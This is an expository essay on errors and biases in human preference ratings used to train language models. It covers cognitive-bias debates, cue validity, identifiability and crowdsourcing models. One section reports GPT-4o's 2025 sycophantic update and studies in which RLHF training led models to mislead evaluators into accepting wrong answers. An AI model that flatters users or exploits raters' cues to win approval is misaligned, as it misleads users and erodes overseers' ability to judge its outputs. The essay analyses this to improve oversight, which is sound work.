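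Gigerenzer attributes the pattern to regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton discovered in the 1880s. Galton observed that the sons of tall fathers were on average shorter than their fathers. But the fathers of tall sons were also on average shorter than their sons, so heights weren't converging on the middle. The two heights are only loosely related, so an extreme value of one usually goes with a less extreme value of the other.

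Researchers can check for this by reversing the comparison. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study with 45 people. When they started from the true figures and looked at the average estimates, people again seemed to overestimate rare causes. When they started from the estimates and looked at the true figures, the same data seemed to show that people underestimate rare causes. Causes that people put at 10 to 100 deaths a year had actually killed roughly 50 to 500.

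Raters can easily look lenient in one comparison and harsh in another, even when both comparisons use the same scores. Suppose raters and experts score the same answers from 0 to 100. Both sets of scores average 50, are equally spread out, and have a correlation of 0.6. For answers that the experts scored at 20, the raters' average is 50 − 0.6 × 30, or 32, so the raters look lenient. For answers that the raters scored at 20, the experts' average is also 32, so the raters look harsh. A developer who saw only the first comparison might subtract 12 points from low ratings. That would turn a 20 into an 8, although the best guess at the experts' score is 32.

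The students' average estimates for rare causes of death were generally too high, and asking more students like them would probably have given similar averages. Gigerenzer's conclusion that their errors were unsystematic therefore goes too far for anyone who plans to average judgements, because independent random errors around the true figures would have roughly cancelled out. His reanalysis mainly undermines the explanation that people tend to exaggerate vivid dangers. People who know little about a cause of death and guess a middling number would produce the same pattern.

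Regression also explains much of the evidence on one kind of overconfidence. In a typical study, people who say they are 100% sure are right about 90% of the time. But if researchers instead select the questions that everyone answered correctly, average confidence is also about 90%, which looks like underconfidence.

### Wording as information

A doctor can tell a patient that 90% of people are alive five years after an operation, or that 10% are dead. More people agree to the operation when they hear the first statement. Many behavioural economists call this an error because the two statements are logically equivalent.

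Gigerenzer argues that the two statements give the patient different information. To decide about the operation, the patient needs to know how many people survive without it. Neither statement includes that number, but the doctor's choice of words hints at it. In experiments by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, 80% to 94% of speakers described an operation in terms of survival when few patients would survive without it. When more would survive anyway, speakers described it in terms of deaths more often. A patient who takes "90% are alive" as an implied recommendation is therefore using evidence.

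Shlomi Sher and McKenzie demonstrated the same thing with water. They put a full glass and an empty glass on a table and asked people to pour half the water into the empty one, then place the "half empty" glass at the edge of the table. Most people moved the glass that had been full. "Half empty" and "half full" describe the same amount of water, but speakers use them for glasses with different histories, and listeners can infer the history from the phrase.

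Gigerenzer applies this reasoning to the disease problem. The risky programme is described fully, but the description of the certain one omits what happens to the other 400 of the 600 people. Many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain programme look better than the gamble. In the version about deaths, "400 people will die" can sound like at least 400, which makes the certain programme look worse. Gigerenzer cites several studies in which the framing effect disappeared once researchers completed the sentence, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". If these results hold up, the effect has little to do with how people feel about gains and losses, because the completed version still describes a gain.

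The disease problem was one of the best replicated effects in Many Labs, but replication can't settle whether the effect is an error, because people everywhere might read an incomplete sentence in the same sensible way.

How much readers can infer from wording depends on why the speaker chose it. A confident tone is useful evidence if writers sound confident mainly when they know the subject. Hosking and colleagues dictated the tone, which removed that connection, so raters who trusted a confident tone may have been following a habit that works well with people.

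The wording of instructions could also affect ratings. If one page asks which response is more helpful and another asks which is less harmful, raters may reasonably infer that the developer has different priorities for each. A difference between the two sets of labels would then come from raters following the instructions as they understood them, and treating it as a framing error would remove information the developer had asked for.

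### Errors that training removes

Writers on cognitive biases often compare them to visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them. Gigerenzer disputes this with evidence from medical tests. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people. A test detects it in 90% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result in 10% of those who don't. Most people can't work out the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease. It is

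(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 100 people, 10 have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 90 without it, nine test positive. So nine of the 18 people who test positive have the disease.

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 160 gynaecologists | 21% | 87% |
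| Final-year medical students | 23% | 88% |
| College students, two-hour course | 10% | 90% |

*Results of teaching people to use natural frequencies, as reported by Gigerenzer.*

The college students were still at 90% three months later. Gigerenzer co-authored all three studies, but he also cites meta-analyses that found a benefit. These results show that a short course can eliminate a large and common error. A correction based on people's answers before the course would make most of their later answers worse.

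Natural frequencies help because the problem has a right answer and a simple way to reach it. There is no comparable method for choosing the better of two essays, so the results don't show that a two-hour course would stop raters from overvaluing length. But they give developers a reason to consider training raters or redesigning the task before adjusting labels.

In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer also argues that psychologists began to find people irrational partly because they changed their experiments. In the 1960s, Tversky himself helped run a study in which each of 24 people had 1,000 trials to learn how a random device behaved. The bias experiments of the 1970s replaced such devices with short written problems that gave people no chance to learn. Raters are in between these two situations, because they make thousands of judgements but won't learn much about their mistakes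 from practice unless somebody tells them which judgements were wrong.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

In an earlier version of the critique, Gigerenzer had argued that several well-known errors largely disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that judgements of frequency can be badly biased too, and that they had themselves discovered some of the cases in which frequencies help.

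Much of the argument concerned Linda, a fictional woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judge her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This is the classic example of the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In a new experiment, Kahneman and Tversky posed questions about 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group of Stanford students estimated how many were bank tellers, and their median answer was between 13 and 20. Another group estimated how many were both bank tellers and active feminists, and their median was over 50. When a third group estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that frequencies help people mainly by making it easier to notice that one group contains the other.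 People who see only one of the two questions can't make that comparison.

They also objected to "normative agnosticism", their term for refusing to call judgements about single events right or wrong. Giving a 99% probability to both an event and its opposite is surely a mistake. A patient whose surgeon is "99% confident" of a full recovery would have good reason to be upset on learning that such predictions come true only 75% of the time. Most people preferred betting that Linda was a feminist bank teller to betting that she was a bank teller, although the second bet wins whenever the first does.

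#### Gigerenzer's answer

In the same issue of the journal, Gigerenzer (1996) replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that the Linda problem tests how people understand words. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by the evidence, and Linda's description makes the feminist answer more plausible. Between 20% and 50% of people also seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not an active feminist, since she is one in the other option. On that reading, neither group contains the other and the rule doesn't apply.

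The betting result is harder to explain this way, because a bet has a definite payoff. Gigerenzer responded to a similar result from a dice game by citing evidence that errors in that problem also mostly disappear when people judge frequencies. This shows people can avoid the error under better conditions, but it doesn't make the losing bet a reasonable choice.

He also rejected the new experiment on Linda, arguing that nobody in the first two groups had contradicted themselves because nobody had answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky had anticipated this objection and compared it to denying that a randomised trial can show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. For training data, their argument is stronger than his, because a reward model learns from everyone's labels together, and those labels can be inconsistent even if each rater is consistent. The experiment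 also suggests that some errors are more likely when raters score responses one at a time than when they compare two side by side.

Gigerenzer's other objection was that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics are too vague to predict anything. One of them is representativeness, the tendency to judge probability by resemblance, as when people decide that Linda resembles a feminist. Psychologists use it to explain why people give base rates too little weight, but they can cite anchoring when people give them too much, so nobody can predict which error to expect. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness by asking people how well a person fits a stereotype, then check whether judgements of probability follow the same order. This works for Linda, but it would not tell a developer how many points to subtract from the rating of a confident answer.

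The two sides disagreed about what some studies had found. Kahneman and Tversky cited an experiment in which people chose between diagnosing a rare and a common disease 250 times and learned the right answer after each attempt. Their later estimates of how often each symptom went with the rare disease showed "no regard for the base-rate frequencies". Gigerenzer pointed out that the experimenters themselves had described base rates as underused, not ignored. Either way, 250 rounds of feedback had not removed the error. Kahneman and Tversky also cited belief in the hot hand as an error that experience fails to correct, but the later reanalysis undermined that example.

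*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* concludes that his position was less extreme than they had claimed. He objects that researchers had assumed, without argument, which norms apply to judgements, but he does not deny that there are norms for judgements about single events.

### Biases as the price of limited thinking

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 article of that name, takes a different view of biases. An ideal reasoner would consider everything relevant to a decision, but people have limited time, attention and memory. The analysis therefore looks for the way of thinking that gives the best results after subtracting the cost of using it:

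value of a strategy = expected benefit of the decision − cost of the thinking

Lieder and colleagues had earlier applied this idea to anchoring. Suppose someone starts from an anchor 16 points below the right answer. Each further step of thought halves the remaining distance, but the effort it takes is as undesirable as 3 points of error. The first step removes 8 points of error and the second removes 4, so both are worthwhile. A third would remove only 2, so the person does best to stop 4 points short. The remaining error is systematic because it is always on the side of the anchor.

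If the penalty for each step were only 1.5 points, a third step would be worthwhile and the remaining error would fall to 2. On this analysis, the size of a bias should therefore depend on how much time people have and what they gain by being accurate. A developer could test this by paying some raters by the hour and others by the comparison. However, researchers have to estimate the penalty for thinking from separate evidence. Otherwise they could make almost any mistake look rational by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort.

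On this view, saving effort leads to bias. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, explain that Gigerenzer's school goes further and holds that a simple rule can sometimes save effort without losing accuracy. One such rule considers the most useful piece of information first and ignores the rest if the first is enough to decide. They report an analysis of 51 real-world datasets. In the median dataset, a rule of this kind did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases. Complicated methods can do worse on new cases because they fit accidental patterns in the old ones. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos openly side with this school. The result also depends on the information in those datasets having a favourable structure.

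### What counts as an error in a preference comparison

These psychologists were not writing about people who compare chatbot answers, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for the work.

| What the rater does | Kahneman and Tversky | Gigerenzer | Resource-rational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a longer response without noticing a false claim in it | An error if the task was to judge accuracy | A reasonable choice if longer responses are usually better in that setting | A reasonable choice if checking would cost more than it gains |
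| Changes their choice when the question has different wording | An error if the two wordings ask for the same thing | A reasonable change if the wording gives a clue about what the developer wants | Possibly the result of saving effort |
| Calls a detailed story more probable than the same story without the details | An error, because each added claim can only lower the probability that everything is true | Not necessarily an error, if the rater took "probable" to mean plausible | Possibly the result of judging by a quick impression |

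*How each position would probably treat three cases.*

The positions differ most over whether to blame the rater, but a developer mainly needs to know whether the label is right. If the task is to choose the more accurate response, a label that favours the less accurate one is wrong, even if it was sensible for a hurried rater to judge by length. Resource-rational analysis shows how a sensible choice can produce a wrong label, because the rater spends the extra minute checking while the developer gets most of the benefit.

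Ecological rationality leaves a similar gap. Dekker and Remic (2018) explain in *Two types of ecological rationality* that Gigerenzer judges a way of thinking by whether it helps people achieve their goals, not by whether it gives them accurate beliefs. A rater's goal may be to finish the batch and pass the quality checks, and a rule that serves this goal can still produce labels that make the model worse.

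The critique is more useful as a warning against assuming that labels are bad because they break a rule of logic. Gigerenzer cites a search of over 100 studies in which people had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, someone could exploit such a person by charging them for each swap, but none of the studies showed this happening. He concedes that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove there was no harm.

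A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent circular preferences, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If 60% of raters choose the first response in each of these pairs, and each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. The raters may have had a good reason for each choice, perhaps because each pair drew attention to a different quality. The circle gives the developer no reason to reverse any particular label.

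## How the responses being judged change a rater's accuracy

A rater's habit of preferring longer responses works well only while longer responses tend to be better. Training a language model on ratings changes the responses that raters see, so a correction for rater errors that works for one version of the model may fail for the next.

### The lens model

People often have to judge something they can't observe directly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed that they rely on visible cues imperfectly related to it, an account known as the lens model. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who used the visible features of biopsy slides to estimate how long patients with Hodgkin's disease, a type of cancer, would live. Researchers then compared the estimates with how many months the patients actually lived.

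When raters can't check whether an answer is true, they can still see its length, layout and tone, and whether it contradicts itself. Their accuracy then depends on how well these cues correlate with quality and how much weight they give each one.

Researchers can separate the two influences with an equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, applied to 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers:

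accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgements and the true values. Re is predictability, or how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the true values. G is matching, or how closely the person's weighting agrees with the best one. Rs is consistency, or how closely the person sticks to their own weighting from case to case. The last term, with C, covers anything useful the person noticed that the researchers didn't include among the cues, and it's usually small.

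On average, matching was 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. Their product is 0.51, close to the average accuracy of 0.55. If predictability fell to 0.40 and nothing else changed, the product would be 0.26, so the person would be about half as accurate despite judging in exactly the same way.

Pooling the judgements of raters who share the same weighting improves only their consistency. With perfect consistency, the average figures give an accuracy of 0.81 × 0.79, or 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth report the same average for formulas that copy a person's weighting and apply it consistently. A reward model trained on thousands of choices does something similar, so it can be more accurate than the individual raters, but it can't make length more informative.

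These averages are poor predictors of raters' accuracy because the tasks had known outcomes and often only a few cues. Accuracy averaged 0.63 with two cues and 0.51 with more than three, and a long answer contains far more than three.

### Cue validity

Cue validity is how often a visible feature points to the better response in a given set of responses. The same feature can have different validity in different sets.

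In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses, and the longer response is better in 700 of them. The validity of length is therefore 70%, and a rater who always picks the longer response makes 300 mistakes. The developer then trains the model in a way that makes its responses longer but no better. In 1,000 new pairs, the longer response is better in only 500, so the same rater makes 500 mistakes.

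Padding lowers the validity of length only when some responses gain more of it than others, because length then reflects padding as well as useful detail. If training added 100 words to every response, the same response in each pair would still be longer, and the validity would stay at 70%.

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* contrasts the regression version of the lens model with a version by Gigerenzer and colleagues that uses "fast-and-frugal" rules. Always choosing the longer response is among the simplest rules of this kind. Most raters presumably consider other things too, so a correction has to change the weight given to length.

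A validity of 70% shifts the log-odds by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the longer response, while a validity of 50% doesn't shift them. If raters treated length as though its validity were 90%, they would shift the log-odds by 2.20.

| Log-odds in favour of the longer response | First set (validity 70%) | Second set (validity 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that raters give to length | 2.20 | 2.20 |
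| Weight that length deserves | 0.85 | 0 |
| Correct amount to subtract | 1.35 | 2.20 |

*An invented example of how the right correction depends on the responses.*

A developer who fitted the correction to the first set would subtract 1.35. In the second set, this would leave length with a weight of 0.85 when it should have none. Subtracting the full 2.20 in the first set would discard information, because length helps identify the better response there.

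Both mistakes can flip labels. In one pair, everything apart from length favours the shorter response by 0.5. If the pair comes from the first set, length outweighs this, and the longer response is better 59% of the time. A developer who had removed length altogether would choose the shorter one and usually be wrong. If the pair comes from the second set, the shorter response is better 62% of the time, but the old correction would still favour the longer one. (This assumes that length and the other evidence are independent once it is known which response is better.)

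Studies of length preference in feedback data don't supply real numbers for this table, because they don't measure how often the longer response was better.

### When training optimises for approval

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

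These ratings are a partly valid cue to quality. OpenAI describes them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

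OpenAI also relied partly on approval to test the update. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. The automated tests generally looked good too, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Once training has made responses better at winning approval, further approval from similar users is weak evidence that the responses have improved.

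The episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of users, and called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish figures for how often users' ratings favoured the better response before and after the update. Like Arena voters, ChatGPT's users were rating answers to their own questions, so hired raters might have rewarded agreement less.

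#### Error rates before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's mistakes directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators judged outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced them. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's answer and its argument. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

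| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong: before, after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: human judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

*Results from Wen and colleagues. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.*

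After the model was trained on human judgements of similar answers, evaluators judged its answers on the reading task less accurately than if they had guessed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the training, so the change isn't explained by a few gullible people. The evaluators also don't seem to have made less effort, since they spent at least as long on the model's outputs as they had before it was trained.

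One likely reason is that some familiar warning signs became less reliable. Wen and colleagues noticed that the untrained model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent. An evaluator who used consistency as a sign of truth would have made more mistakes after the model was trained.

However, later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and found that it cut the passages in the reading task so short that about 86% to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o made this assessment by comparing the full and shortened passages. The reward models were not given the passage, so they couldn't check an answer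 against it and could reward only what sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training based on Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, after staying at about 50% in the original setup. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The programming task had a similar fault, because the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Its reward also came from tests chosen to imitate how people check programs, so no human ratings went into the training.

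The error rates still show that the same people can be much less accurate with one set of responses than with another, but not how often ordinary training produces responses that are so hard to judge. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they regard as importantly different from feedback from hired raters. None of this work measured the validity of a particular cue, such as length, across successive rounds of training.

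### Whether raters can keep up

Raters might rely less on length once they notice that longer answers have stopped being better. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, tested whether people adapt to cues in this way. Their 909 participants repeatedly chose one of three geometric shapes and earned its area minus its price. For one group, the computer preselected an option. A second group always saw one option of a particular shape, such as a square. A third group saw a decoy that was plainly worse than one of the other options and could make that option look more attractive.

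The researchers varied how often these cues pointed to the best option, and after each choice they showed participants what every option would have paid. Participants followed a cue more often if it had been right more often before. When the preselected option had been best about as often as expected by chance, there was no default effect on average. This could help explain why the size of a bias varies so much between experiments, since the relationship between cues and outcomes also varies.

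The adjustment was small, though. A 20-percentage-point difference in how often the cue had been right, the same as the drop in the length example, changed choices by about 3 to 4 points. Participants could see each option's size and price, so they may have paid less attention to the cue than raters who have little other information. The experiment also didn't change how often a cue was right partway through, so it can't show how quickly people stop using a cue that no longer works.

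#### When intuition becomes reliable

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when people's intuitions deserve trust. Klein, unlike Kahneman, had mainly studied successful intuitions, such as those of fire commanders. The two agreed that skilled intuition requires valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them, and that good feedback helps expertise develop.

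Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Infections have early signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political events are too complex to predict, so years of experience don't help.

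Raters probably have reliable cues to a response's quality for some questions but not others. A rater who knows Python can run a short program and see whether it works. A rater without medical training who is judging advice about a treatment may have little to go on except tone, length and layout. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule in most professions. A rater could therefore be very good at judging whether an explanation is clear but poor at judging whether it is true.

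The second condition looks harder to meet, because a rater who approves a plausible falsehood may never learn that it was false. A developer could give raters feedback on pairs with known answers, though this would help less if those pairs were easier than the others or came from an older model.

Some feedback could make the problem worse. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and confirmed his own predictions. Similarly, if a developer scored raters by how often they agreed with the majority, a mistake that most of them shared would look correct.

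All this is an inference from other kinds of work, since Kahneman and Klein didn't study people who rate AI outputs. Outsiders also don't know how much feedback raters usually get.

Asking raters how confident they are wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends more on whether the information in front of them is consistent than on how good it is. The reading task fits this description, since evaluators more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues call this result preliminary, and their payment scheme for the programming task deliberately discouraged people from reporting uncertainty.

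#### What kind of feedback helps

Telling raters which labels were wrong may not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth examined 163 tasks in which people had a chance to learn, with about 100 practice judgements on average. Accuracy rose by 0.18, but they found no evidence that telling people the correct outcomes contributed. Explaining how the cues related to the truth did help people weight them better and more consistently. Earlier studies had found outcomes useful in simple tasks, for example with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. This may be why people could learn from outcomes when choosing shapes, and it makes the same method less promising for long answers.

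The equivalent for raters would be to tell them that the longer response was better in only half of recent pairs. A developer can calculate that figure only from pairs where someone has established which response is better without relying on length, and would have to recalculate it whenever training changed the responses.

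## What can and cannot be learned about errors from the labels

Pairs with independently established answers are expensive, but a developer may already have hundreds of thousands of labels. The developer can use those labels alone to estimate random errors and some differences between raters, but not an error that most raters share and that depends on the response itself. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning that two explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind would not favour either.

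### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

The general argument comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). They imagine a program that is meant to infer what a person wants from the person's actions. The program needs a reward function, which gives the value of each action to the person, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases.

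Suppose a program can already predict everything a person does, so further observation would not improve its predictions. It still has to split the behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

For a rater who always picks the longer response, three extreme explanations fit perfectly:

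- The rater wants to pick longer responses and is fully rational.
- The rater wants to avoid longer responses and gets every choice wrong.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and picks longer responses regardless.

The explanation that a psychologist might give, that the rater wants accurate answers but overrates length, fits no better than these.

Scientists often settle such ties with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. The extreme explanations are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. A realistic explanation is probably much longer, because it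 would have to include details such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that it is longer is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs normative assumptions, which it cannot learn by observation. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A developer can dismiss extreme explanations, such as that raters get every choice wrong, but it's harder to choose between two believable ones.

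### Length in preference comparisons

Suppose raters respond to quality but also give length too much weight:

log-odds of choosing B over A = q(B) − q(A) + γ × (L(B) − L(A))

Here q is the quality of a response, L is its length in hundreds of words, and γ (gamma) is how much raters overrate each extra hundred words. Adding this error to the quality gives each response y a single score, r(y) = q(y) + γ × L(y). The log-odds that a rater prefers response B to response A are then r(B) − r(A), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no term for length error. A reward model whose scores can depend on length can therefore learn r directly and fit the data exactly as well with γ = 0.

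In the earlier pair, 62 of 100 raters chose the long response B over the short response A. Suppose B is 300 words longer.

| γ | Lead that B owes to overrated length | B's lead in quality | Better response | Predicted votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | B | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | B | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | A | 62% |

*Three explanations of the same vote.*

More raters would make the estimate of the total lead of 0.5 more precise, but would provide no evidence for one row over another. Comparisons between responses of equal length don't help either. Overrating length doesn't affect these comparisons, so they can correctly rank the short responses among themselves and the long ones among themselves, but they can't determine how far to move all the long responses up or down relative to the short ones.

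A developer can estimate length bias from the labels by assuming that quality is unrelated to length, so that any advantage of longer responses is an error. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports such an estimate for MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 identified raters. Responses at least 1.5 times as long as the ones they were compared with had an advantage of 0.99 log-odds, or about 73% of the votes. The paper notes that this figure counts every win by a longer response as bias, although longer answers are sometimes better.

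They also prove that when each rater has a separate bias towards some feature, the votes determine how the raters' biases differ but not their average bias, as with the severity of exam markers. Suppose one rater overrates long responses by 1.5 points and another by 0.5. Their votes on the same pairs show the one-point difference, but biases of 1.0 and 0 would produce the same votes if the long responses were really half a point better than the developer thought. Raters also need the same kind of overlap as markers, and a pair counts towards it only if one response has the feature and the other doesn't.

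Ferrara and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated raters who had known biases towards responses signed with particular kinds of names. For the two features, the estimated biases correlated with the real ones at 0.95 and 0.98. To set the average level, a developer has to add an assumption, such as that the feature should stay as common as it was before training. The researchers call this choice normative and say that the labels don't determine it.

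### Close calls and hidden differences

A narrow vote can also mean either that two responses are close in quality or that the difference between them is hard to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets the rationality parameter β vary from pair to pair, because some differences are harder to notice than others. If two responses differ in quality by 0.2 and β is 1, the log-odds are 0.2. If they differ by 2 but the difference is so hard to see that β is only 0.1, the log-odds are the same. About 55% of raters choose the better response in both cases. Asking more raters gives a better estimate of the product of β and the quality difference, but not of either one separately. The second case matters more for safety, because the worse response may have a serious flaw that few raters notice.

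Labels can sometimes show that a single score for each response doesn't explain them. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. The majority is right on every pair. But if single scores explained the votes, A's lead over C would be its lead over B (0.4 log-odds) plus B's lead over C (2.0), or 2.4, and it is actually 0.4. With 100 votes on each pair, B wins 128 comparisons and A wins 120, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, even though A is better and won their direct comparison.

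Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. The inconsistency made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score for each model was correct. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.008). The votes came from many people asking different questions, so the inconsistency could come from pooling their votes rather than from limited attention.

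This check would miss the length error above, because r(B) − r(A) fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Xing makes the same point about a preference for familiar formats or concise answers.

### Elicitation effects and random assignment

Elicitation effects are easier to measure, because a developer can change how a question is put without changing the responses. Suppose response A has log-odds of 0.9 over B when it comes first on the page and 0.3 when it comes second. If coming first always adds the same amount p, and coming second takes it away, then

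quality + p = 0.9 and quality − p = 0.3

Quality therefore contributes 0.6 and position 0.3. In percentages, A wins 71% of the votes in first place and 57% in second, and would win about 65% without the position effect. The developer has to assign the order at random, because if A always came first, the labels would contain only the total of 0.9, and any split between quality and position would fit them.

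Calling an effect of response order an error also requires a norm, namely that the order of two responses has nothing to do with their quality, but hardly anyone would dispute it. The two orders also have an obvious midpoint, unlike two wordings of an instruction.

A developer can't change a response's length without changing the response itself, but can edit it so that only one feature changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this and compares people's choices between edited responses with the choices in ordinary training data. Such an experiment can show how much a feature influences raters, but not how much it should. For example, a preference for the longer version looks like an error if the editor added only repetition, but if the editor added an example, someone still has to decide what the example is worth. The experiment can also exaggerate a feature's influence because, as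 the paper suggests, people may notice a feature more when nothing else differs.

According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased user who learns from experience can behave exactly like an unbiased user whose environment offers rewards on a different scale. Observation alone can't distinguish the two, so the paper proposes changing the rewards to see how the user reacts.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

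A developer could also look for unreliable raters by checking how often raters agree with one another. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to recover patients' true answers from several imperfect records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse of crowdsourcing. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each label for each true answer. Nobody knows the true answers, so the usual algorithm starts with a guess. It estimates how likely each answer is from the votes and the raters' current error rates, updates the error rates by comparing each rater's votes with those estimates, and repeats.

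A simple case shows why this can work without an answer key. Three raters choose between two answers and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The first two agree on 74% of the questions, because both are right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only the true accuracies and their mirror image of 10%, 20% and 40% produce these three figures. This is the same reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A developer who assumes that raters are usually right can rule out the mirror image and recover the true accuracies.

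The model can then overrule a majority. If the rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time pick B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1. (This assumes that both answers were equally likely before the vote.)

All of this depends on the raters' errors being independent given the true answer, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. A shared bias violates this assumption. Suppose four raters always choose the longer response, a fifth checks the facts and is always right, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. The four always agree with each other, and the fifth agrees with them half the time. Dawid and Skene's model estimates that the four are perfect and the fifth is guessing, even though the four are right only half the time.

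Some versions of the model also estimate how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one, called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on the rater's ability multiplied by how easy the item is. This helps with items that make raters guess. But a pair of responses that misleads most raters produces the same votes as an easier pair in which the other response is better, so the two cases can't be told apart from the votes.

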